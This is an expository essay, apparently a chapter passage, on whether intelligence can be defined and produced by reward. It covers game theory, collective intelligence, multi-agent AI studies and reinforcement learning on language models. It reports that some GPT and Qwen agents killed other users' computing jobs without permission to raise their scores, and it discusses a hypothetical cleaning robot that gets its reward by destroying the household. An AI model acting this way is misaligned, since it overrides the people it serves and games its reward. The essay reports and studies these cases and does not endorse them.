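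Income is probably a poor measure of ability, but someone who defined intelligence as reward, and took income as the reward, would have to conclude that intelligence tests are poor measures of intelligence. Many people choose work that pays less because they like it. Those who do want money start with different amounts of it. An investor who inherits $2 million and earns 3% makes $60,000 in a year, while one who starts with $20,000 and earns 12% makes $2,400. The first gains 25 times as much with a quarter of the rate of return. Luck matters too. If 1,000 investors each have an even chance of beating the market every year, about one of them will do so ten years in a row.

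Chen makes a similar point with the example of a person inside a robot that has superhuman strength and precision. Together they will do better at almost any physical task than the person would alone, but few people would say the robot makes the person more intelligent. Wealth, health and useful relatives can also increase a person's long-term reward without making the person more intelligent.

This is consistent with Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives every agent the same environments and averages over chance, so neither an inheritance nor luck favors one agent over another. But each person lives only once, in a different environment from everyone else's. The definition concerns the reward a person would receive on average across many possible lives, and the reward they receive in their actual life is weak evidence of that average.

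### A definition built around new goals

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. This definition stays close to what psychologists test. For measurement, they replace the novel goal with a new, standardised task that has verifiably correct answers. Their parallel definition of artificial intelligence refers to an artificial system instead of a person.

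Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at goals, but each condition they add addresses a difficulty in applying that definition to people. They count only perception and thought, which excludes the robot's strength and the investor's inheritance. They require the goal to be novel, which excludes habits and rehearsed answers. When questions have correct answers, the examiner doesn't have to guess what the person values, although the person still has to try.

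The word "maximal" is meant to account for people who don't always try. Suppose one person scores 90, 40, 85, 30 and 45 on five equally hard puzzles because they keep losing interest, while another scores 70 every time. The second person has the higher average, 70 to 58, but the first has the higher best score, 90 to 70. An employer who needs reliable work should care about the average, but the first person has shown a greater capacity. However, a person's highest score can be due to luck, and it tends to rise with the number of attempts, so the examiner needs several high scores before drawing a conclusion.

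Gignac and Szodorai reject defining intelligence as adaptation to the environment. According to Chen, they argue that this definition is far too broad, since even bacteria adapt, and that adaptation need not involve thought. Migratory birds, for example, are well adapted to the seasons, but they partly inherit their migratory behaviour. Chen agrees and adds that successful adaptation is better understood as a result of intelligence than as its definition.

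This argument is strong against anyone who counts every successful adaptation as intelligent, but weaker against Legg and Hutter, who would give a migrating bird a low score for the same reason as a tardigrade. The two definitions still disagree about inherited or practised skill. An agent born with the right policy for every environment would have the highest universal intelligence, while Gignac and Szodorai would give it no credit for achieving goals it had already been prepared for. Like Chollet's definition, their condition ignores a doctor's long-practised skill, which is a drawback. It also requires the examiner to know what each person has encountered before.

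### Where people share a goal

People can be compared by reward when they accept the same goal, as they often do. Exam candidates want marks, for example, and chess players want to win. Chen criticises the definition but accepts that it allows two stock traders to be compared fairly by their profits from a day's trading. The university staff and students who competed with a simple learning program also had a common task, so their average rewards could be meaningfully compared.

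Even when two traders share a goal, comparing them fairly takes many days of results, because one day's profit is mostly luck. Suppose one trader gains $1,000 a day on average and the other breaks even, but each trader's daily results have a standard deviation of $10,000. If the results are independent and follow a bell curve, the better trader has a 53% chance of being ahead after one day and an 87% chance after 250 trading days. The traders also need the same starting capital and the same information, or differences in these will affect their profits.

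Bridge tournaments reduce the effect of luck by having different pairs play the same hands at different tables, a format called duplicate bridge. Each pair's score depends on how it did compared with others who held the same cards, so a pair with bad cards can win by losing less than the others did. The score measures the pair's skill at bridge rather than either player's general intelligence, but it comes much closer than a salary does to measuring intelligence as defined here.

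## Applying the definition to groups and social life

A bridge player's results depend on other people as well as on the cards, and the same is true of most human activities. This raises two separate problems for a definition of intelligence based on reward. An agent may live among other agents that pursue their own rewards, or a group may itself be the agent whose intelligence we want to measure.

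### Two rational players who both do badly

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are the usual payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for each of you | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for each of you |

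Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. It is therefore the best reply to either choice, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the players needn't be selfish. People who rationally pursue any goals, including generous ones, may all achieve less than if they had acted differently.

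This is consistent with defining intelligence as reward. Each player is part of the other's environment, and in a single round defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But we can't predict how well the pair will do by adding up the members' individual good sense.

Two identical programs are a more awkward case. Each can be sure that the other will make the same choice, so the alternatives seem to be 3 each or 1 each. Defecting is still the recommended choice in classical game theory, because neither program's choice causes the other's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, treat their own choice as evidence about the copy's, and cooperate.

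Legg and Hutter's formula can't reward this kind of reasoning directly, because each environment is a program that stays the same whichever agent is being tested. If the environment contains a program that cooperates, an agent that defects earns 5, while an exact copy of the program also cooperates and earns only 3.

### When the environment is also learning

If a player knew the others' policies, finding the best reply would be an ordinary single-agent problem. Without that knowledge, according to Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2009), the idea of an optimal strategy for one agent is "not meaningful", because the best choice depends on what the others choose.

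Learning makes this harder. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of two programs learning rock-paper-scissors. If one favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, so the first has to change again, and this may continue indefinitely. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the effect is stronger when the agents know less about each other's policies.

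A best policy may still exist. If an opponent always plays whatever would have beaten your last move, you can win every round after the first. When you have just played paper, for example, the opponent will play scissors, so you play rock. An opponent with a fixed learning rule is an ordinary environment in Legg and Hutter's sense, because their environments may depend on the whole history. A fixed best policy therefore exists unless the opponent can also change its learning rule in response to yours.

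An agent can also change what others learn. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, use this game, where the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player one point more than Up whichever column the other player picks. But the column player's best reply to Down is Left, and the best reply to Up is Right. Suppose the column player starts with Right and then plays the best reply to the row player's previous move. Over 100 rounds, always playing Down earns 4 points in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, for a total of 202. Always playing Up earns 3 points every round, for a total of 300. The row player therefore earns more by teaching the column player to play Right, and this counts toward its intelligence if intelligence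 is defined as long-term reward.

Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for each player to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, even one whom another policy could exploit. For example, against someone who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, always playing paper gains 0.25 points a round on average. Shoham and colleagues report that the winners of real tournaments are never equilibrium players. The winner of a 2005 tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants attributed the victory to reading opponents' minds.

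Powers and Shoham therefore judge a learner by three standards. It should do nearly as well as the best reply against a chosen class of opponents, get at least the payoff it can guarantee itself against any other opponent, and do nearly as well as possible against copies of itself. This is a sensible compromise, but the examiner has to choose the class of opponents.

### Reasoning about an equally complex agent

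An agent that learns by updating probabilities, as AIXI does, will learn to predict another agent if it starts by giving that agent's policy a nonzero probability. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth". Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who meet it, know the rules of a repeated game and reply optimally to their beliefs will come close to an equilibrium.

Agents of equal complexity have difficulty meeting this condition, because each player's best policy depends on its beliefs about the other, whose policy depends on beliefs about the first. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players consider only policies of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever", including the one that never defects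 first. The best reply to any beliefs about these policies is also on the list, so each player has a grain of truth.

If the list of strategies also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, the best reply is no longer on the list. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because an agent that finds the best reply usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

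They solve the problem with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it to find out whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with more than a given probability. Someone could try to defeat the oracle by writing a program that queries whether the program itself is more likely to output 0 or 1, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. The oracle can answer this query at random, so the program outputs each digit half the time and neither answer is wrong. With this device, they construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best replies to beliefs about the class.

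A program can only approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, and nobody can tell when an answer has become accurate. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, extend the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also supply a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which they say the 2016 paper hadn't fully solved.

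A grain of truth isn't enough when the agents also have to learn the rules. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads, the second wins only a third of the rounds but could win all of them by showing tails, tails, heads. Leike and colleagues prove that both players can continue like this forever if they start with dogmatic priors, which make any departure from a set policy look disastrous.

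Agents that pick a hypothesis at random and act on it for a while approach an equilibrium, even in an unknown game. This solves a hard theoretical problem, but reaching an equilibrium is a weak standard for social intelligence, since two players who always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are also in equilibrium.

### Tests that include other agents

In the test with Good and Evil given to university staff and a learning program, the other characters followed a fixed pattern, so nobody had to win their trust or predict their reactions. Robert Axelrod's tournaments, which began in 1979, came closer to a social test. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) describes how 14 invited researchers submitted programs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat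 had the highest total, averaging 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that constant mutual cooperation would earn. It also won a second tournament with 63 programs.

A small example shows how far such a result depends on the opponents. These are the points that three policies earn over 200 rounds:

| Policy | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
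| Always cooperate | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Always defect | 1,000 | 200 | 204 |
| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 199 | 600 |

If the three opponents are equally common, always defecting has the highest average, with 468 points to tit-for-tat's 466. Without the opponent that always cooperates, tit-for-tat averages about 400 points and always defecting 202.

Rapoport and colleagues found that Axelrod's ranking also depended on the tournament's format and scoring. They divided the 15 programs into three groups in every possible way and had the group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and another program won 30%. If Axelrod had counted matches won instead of points, tit-for-tat would have come last, because it can never outscore its opponent.

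Under the reward definition, points count rather than wins, because points are the reward. Legg and Hutter's formula determines how much each opponent counts by giving the most weight to environments with short programs. Tit-for-tat needs only a few instructions, while an opponent as complex as a person would need an enormous program, unless a short one generated a whole world with people in it. The formula may therefore mostly measure how well an agent handles very simple opponents.

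In 2011, José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors proposed an alternative called the Darwin-Wallace distribution, in which the test environments contain other agents. Agents that did well in earlier environments are more likely to appear in later ones. This would give social skill more weight, but an unchanged agent's score would fall as its rivals improved.

### When the group is the agent

An examiner can also treat several agents as one and score them together. If we add the two players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, a pair of cooperators earns 6 and a pair of defectors earns 2. The defectors score poorly as a single agent, although each makes the best reply to the other.

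In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Poole and Mackworth count companies and countries as agents. A single ant may not be very intelligent, but its colony finds food, exploits it efficiently and adapts when conditions change. Companies manufacture computers that no individual fully understands. Poole and Mackworth conclude that human society, viewed as an agent, is "arguably the most intelligent agent known".

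That is reasonable if we are asking what an agent can bring about. But human society has billions of bodies and inherited tools, so comparing it with one person is like comparing the investor who inherited $2 million with the one who started with $20,000. It is also unclear what society's reward is. A company's owners may agree on profit, but the members of a group often want different things.

Suppose three council members have money for only one new project:

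| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Ben | Park | Clinic | Library |
| Cleo | Clinic | Library | Park |

Ana and Cleo prefer the library to the park, Ana and Ben prefer the park to the clinic, and Ben and Cleo prefer the clinic to the library. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. This violates the transitivity axiom, so the council has no utility function to maximise. If the members vote on two projects and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

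If three members rank three options at random, the chance of a circle like this is only 1 in 18. When one occurs, an examiner might try adding up the members' utilities. If each member gives 1 point to their first choice, 0.5 to their second and 0 to their third, all three projects tie at 1.5. Doubling Cleo's points makes the clinic win with 2.5.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain why we can't determine from the members' preferences whether to double Cleo's points. The scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary, so adding them up is like adding up payments in different currencies without knowing the exchange rates. We can be sure that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. By this test, mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, but none of the council's projects is better than another. To score the council, the examiner has to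 choose the exchange rates, and the score will partly depend on that choice.

### The collective intelligence factor

Psychologists avoid this problem by giving groups tasks and scoring the results themselves. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* on two studies of 699 people who worked in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three did tasks such as brainstorming and solving visual puzzles. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation. This factor also predicted how well the groups played checkers against a computer.

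The second study, of 152 groups, gave a similar figure of 44%. The factor correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with the members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower.

The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because it reflects fairly weak correlations between tasks. If every pair of the five tasks had a correlation of 0.28, the first factor would account for (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42%. Even if the tasks were uncorrelated, it would account for at least 20%, because the calculation picks out the combination of tasks that varies most. In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from this and later studies and concluded that a general factor explained little of the variation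 on many of the tasks.

In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta also challenged the finding about individual intelligence. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ, while Woolley's correlation of 0.15 implies that members' average intelligence accounts for about 2%. In Bates and Gupta's studies, groups with more women or more equal turn-taking did no better.

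In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found support for a collective intelligence factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts its score better than its members' individual skill does. The factor is therefore hard to dismiss as an accident of small samples, though Woolley co-wrote both papers. These results also differ so much from those of Bates and Gupta that the importance of individual ability seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on how researchers measure it.

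### When each user has their own AI agent

Groups of AI agents allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can use the same model for every member and change only how the group is organised. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The comparison used 77 scenarios in four settings, where the agents shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging software changes.

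In the computing setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted more work done than the budget allowed. The table shows how much of the best achievable value two models delivered:

| Organisation | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents never acted, and the share that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen. In the group orders and bookings, agents often failed to use what others had told them. They nearly always sent the relevant request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time.

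The teams' disadvantage was often fixable. In the clinic, better instructions to every agent raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, while a single agent without those instructions achieved 84.3%. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from completing an order while they had unread messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded. Besides working alone, the single agent had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly.

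Agents can also do well by the group's reward while doing things that some users might reasonably object to. Some GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission, and runs where this happened usually scored higher.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model had to divide themselves between shared resources to complete eight jobs. Groups running one model, Sol, completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each received a different one. The different numbers hardly changed the overall share of agents that chose the most popular resource, but they helped the agents spread out better within each group.

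The computer scientist Barbara Grosz proposed a standard for teamwork that doesn't depend on a group score. As quoted by Poole and Mackworth in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, she asks whether a computer could work in a team for a long time, in uncertain and changing conditions, without its teammates noticing that it wasn't human. Poole and Mackworth add that such a teammate has to know when to ask questions and when not to act. This standard tests qualities that a group's total score can hide, but a machine would fail it if being unusually helpful revealed that it wasn't human.

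### Whether human ability is itself social

In *The Social Embedding of Intelligence*, Bruce Edmonds objects to treating intelligence as something an individual has apart from society. Edmonds argues that people develop their intelligence by using the society around them, and that a machine would need to live in a culture for a long time before it could keep passing the Turing test. Poole and Mackworth also list culture as a main source of human intelligence, alongside biology and lifelong learning.

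Esther Herrmann and co-authors found evidence for part of this view in 2007. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social ones involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what someone else was trying to do.

| | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
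|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

In one social task, an experimenter showed how to open a tube with a reward inside. Children tended to copy the method, while apes tended to try to break the tube or use their teeth. The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Still, children did better than apes on social tasks and about as well as chimpanzees on physical ones, which suggests that young children differ from apes mainly in learning from others, not in general reasoning. How people came to have that skill and whether the pursuit of reward could explain it are separate questions.

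A defender of the reward definition can reply that culture is part of the environment. A demonstration is an observation, and a child who copies it and gets the prize has earned more reward. This reply works well for a young child, but less clearly for an adult who already has language and arithmetic, because culture is then part of the agent as well as the environment. The definition can still be used to score that adult, but it provides no way to determine how much of the score is due to other people.

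The reply also depends on the weight the examiner gives social environments. If physical and social tasks count equally, the children score 71% and the chimpanzees about 52%. If social tasks have only 5% of the weight, the children score about 68% and the chimpanzees about 66%. Legg and Hutter's formula could easily produce a similarly small gap, because it gives less weight to environments that need longer programs, and an environment that contains a culture probably needs a long one.

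## Whether pursuing reward is what produces intelligence

Defining intelligence as the ability to earn reward doesn't explain how an agent gets that ability. Race times can measure a runner's fitness even if that fitness came from training and inheritance rather than racing. Likewise, reward can measure an agent's intelligence whether or not pursuing reward produced it.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), written at the AI company DeepMind, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and language, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This differs from Sutton's older hypothesis that reward can express every goal. A reward could express the goal of a clean kitchen even if no robot ever became intelligent by pursuing it.

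### A simple reward in a rich world

One example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is for being less hungry. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember the places. It may also have to bluff to stop other squirrels stealing its store. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which would do better if it could tell dirty utensils from clean ones, predict mess from what people say, and persuade young children to make less of it. Neither agent gets a separate reward for perception, language or social skill.

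The choice of reward may hardly matter. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. It could walk along a beach gathering them, but it would collect more by learning about tides, using vehicles or persuading people to help. Suppose it can collect 500 pebbles a day alone, or spend 100 days recruiting 20 helpers who then each collect 500 a day alongside it. After 1,000 days, the solitary collector has 500,000 pebbles and the recruiter's group has 900 × 21 × 500, or 9.45 million. Over any period shorter than 105 days, though, recruiting yields fewer pebbles, and on an empty planet it is impossible. So the abilities that help the agent depend on the time span and the environment as well as on the reward.

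Legg and Hutter use many environments to measure general ability, while Silver and colleagues think a single environment, if varied enough, can produce it. For example, an animal that eats fruit may meet a new tree every day and may also have to cope with injury or drought, so it has to apply old lessons to new situations within its lifetime.

Silver and colleagues' main practical example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. In Go its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It developed new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, though nobody rewarded it for either. They accept that such games are far narrower than the natural world. McGill University's slides on their paper call its argument a thought experiment and say most environments in reinforcement learning research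 aren't rich enough to test it.

### What the hypothesis leaves open about learning

These examples show that certain abilities would increase an agent's reward, but not that an agent could acquire them. The main hypothesis is about what a good reward maximiser would be able to do, however it was built. In a 2021 interview titled *What is AI?*, Sutton told the psychologist Stephen José Hanson that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

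Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in rich environments would in practice become generally intelligent. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments. They also allow an agent to have inborn knowledge and to learn from signals other than reward, for example by watching other agents.

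The conjecture is much harder to establish than the main hypothesis. A pebble collector's first attempts at persuasion will probably earn nothing, while walking along the beach earns 500 pebbles a day. An agent that learns from reward may therefore stop trying to persuade people long before it becomes good at it.

### Whether anyone could test it

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and offer reward as the explanation of intelligence. Roitblat compares this to a character in Molière who says opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Sutton invites the objection when he says in the interview that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by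 definition".

The argument is no longer circular if researchers measure the abilities separately from reward. They could train an agent to collect pebbles and then test whether it understands sentences, and no definition guarantees that it would. Silver and colleagues also recognise that any behaviour fits some reward, as with the player who only wanted to say "two". They make the stronger claim that abilities will appear under rewards that nobody designed to produce them.

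The general hypothesis that pursuing reward produces intelligence is close to untestable, because a defender could always blame a failed experiment on too simple an environment or too weak an algorithm. An experiment can refute a version that names the reward, the environment and the learning method, and most of the useful evidence concerns such versions.

Roitblat adds that a useful ability may not have arisen because it was useful. Similarly, the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the decorated triangular spaces between its arches, are a by-product of the arches, though they look as if the architect planned them for the decoration.

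### What the designers built in

Roitblat also argues that AlphaZero's designers did much of the work. They gave it the rules, a way to search through possible moves, and a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move. It never had to learn that it was playing a game or that players take turns. In Roitblat's view, reward can only select among actions already available, so a mouse in a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however great the reward.

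This is a good objection to the view that reward works on a blank slate, but Silver and colleagues don't hold that view. It is weaker as an argument that reward creates nothing new. An agent with ten basic actions can combine them into 10²⁰ sequences of twenty actions, and no designer has examined more than a tiny fraction of these. AlphaZero's designers supplied the legal moves, but the new openings came from its training. The objection does show that "enough" is the wrong word, since reward needs suitable material to select from.

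### Behaviourism and economic man

In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov (2022), an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, criticises the hypothesis as too familiar and traces it to two older ideas. Economists described people as rational pursuers of wealth, and behaviourist psychologists explained animal and human behaviour by the rewards and punishments that had followed earlier behaviour. Silver and colleagues respond to the comparison with behaviourism by saying that their agents can build and use internal states. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists never denied inner states but treated them as secondary.

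Behaviourism had the most difficulty explaining what people do, because nobody could identify their rewards. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", but might also say "crooked" or suggest lunch, and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner couldn't show which past reward had produced the remark. The same difficulty applies to the claim that pursuing reward produces human intelligence. It matters less for artificial agents, because their designers know what the reward is.

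Glukhov's economic examples raise the same problem. The typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, and many criminals would earn more over a lifetime from honest work. Defenders can add personal fulfilment to the reward, but if they add something new to fit every counterexample, the hypothesis explains nothing. Sutton also broadens the reward in the interview. When Hanson describes animals that kept pressing a lever for food and ignored a bowl of free food nearby, Sutton replies that our rewards probably include understanding the world.

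Glukhov also thinks the kitchen robot might keep the room clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Such unintended ways of earning reward undermine the claim that a robot maximising cleanliness must understand children and talk to them, because it needs those skills only if it has no easier way to keep the kitchen clean. They don't show that the robot lacks ability, since getting rid of a family takes planning.

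### What evolution supplied

Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle, which may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. They suggest that evolution can also be seen as maximising a reward, reproductive success. Evolution would then explain the brain a baby is born with, and learning from reward would explain much of what the adult can do.

This reply changes the agent from the gazelle to its ancestors. The gazelle that runs has never been rewarded for running, and the ancestors that survived weren't one agent learning over a long life. Glukhov doubts that evolution maximises anything. Most genetic changes make no difference to reproduction, and natural selection mainly removes harmful ones. Plants also have by far the greatest biomass of any kind of organism, though they have no brains.

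Plants are hard for the hypothesis to explain. If reproductive success is the reward and the natural world is as rich as an environment can be, most lineages have pursued reward in a rich environment for hundreds of millions of years without developing language or planning. A defender can reply that a plant would gain nothing from planning in its surroundings. That may be right, but then "a rich environment" has to mean one in which intelligence benefits the particular organism, and the hypothesis predicts much less.

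### Abilities from predicting text

Language models are the best evidence against the practical conjecture. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of a text, and this has given them a much wider range of abilities than any earlier program learned from reward. Silver and Sutton, two of the hypothesis's proponents, write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that reinforcement learning had mastered many games and simulations but had not carried over to open-ended problems in the real world, while a single language model could write poetry, solve physics problems and diagnose illnesses.

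Calling each correct prediction a reward would stretch the hypothesis too far. A model in this first stage of training doesn't act on anything, because its guess has no effect on which word comes next. Training also gives it the right answer every time, whereas an agent that learns from reward receives only a measure of how well its own action went. A better defence of the hypothesis is that people wrote the text while pursuing their own goals, so the model may have inherited abilities that the pursuit of reward first produced. That would still mean an agent can become broadly capable without pursuing reward itself.

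### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reward became important again in the next stage of training. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model already trained on text and gave it problems with checkable answers, without showing it any human reasoning to imitate. The model, R1-Zero, earned reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, its first-try accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it remained weak at tasks such as writing.

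The method compares the model's answers with each other. The model answers each question 16 times, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Leaving out the reward for tags, the scores are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
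|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A single success among 16 attempts has a strong effect, but if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that question. This kind of training therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

### New abilities or existing ones

Training on reward might give a model new abilities, or it might only make existing ones more reliable. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, it will probably fail on the first try, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries. Training that raises its success rate to 80% would greatly improve its first-try score, even though the model could already solve the problem.

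In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reward did much better on the first try, but the original models often caught up given enough attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says the training can even eliminate some rare solutions, but argues that a suitable curriculum can extend what the model can solve.

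*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training with reward. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, though some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, since the answers are single numbers. In a separate experiment, 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even when correct answers in the wrong format counted, so better formatting doesn't explain the whole gain.

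The best evidence on the other side comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only for a correctly formatted solution that ended in the right letter. They limited the length of its output, so on harder problems it didn't have room to apply the rules one at a time.

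On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After training with reward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. For example, it had seen rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", and it began to turn "bae" directly into "a". Training the model to imitate its own successful solutions worked faster at first but then stalled, partly because the model also copied invalid steps in those solutions.

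Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplified logic circuits. After training with reward, it solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step method, using 16 attempts per circuit. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts per circuit. The trained model also correctly applied a shortcut on seven of nine circuits, though its training had never required that shortcut.

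No finite number of failures proves that a solution was impossible for the original model. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has about a 90% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. But a solution that rare is of little use, so it is reasonable to say that the training created a usable ability.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) explains why the studies disagree. If a model already produces complete solutions sometimes, reward makes them more frequent. If it has all the component skills but rarely combines them, reward may teach it to do so. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that could perform every component reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough for them to start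 improving.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports the last part of this account. In it, training with reward on basic skills transferred only weakly to harder tasks that needed skills the model hadn't practised.

Roitblat was therefore right that reward needs material to work on, but wrong to conclude that it can't produce anything new from that material. These experiments don't test the full hypothesis, because a model that answers set questions isn't acting in a rich environment.

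### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that an agent trained to match human judgement can't find strategies that people fail to appreciate. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago, for instance, might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and only interacting with the world could have corrected it. They want to build agents that learn continuously over years from measurable results, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam marks. The user would help choose the measurements.

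Silver and Sutton's example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning. This shows how far experience can extend human knowledge, but not that AlphaProof could have succeeded without the human proofs. Silver and Sutton are also more cautious than they were in 2021. They write that "there is an argument" that a single reward may be sufficient for broad intelligence, and they allow that human data may have a role.

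Both have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion and plans to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton's Oak Lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The valuation and the estimate reflect investors' and Sutton's confidence, but they aren't evidence that the approach works.

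### If the hypothesis is false

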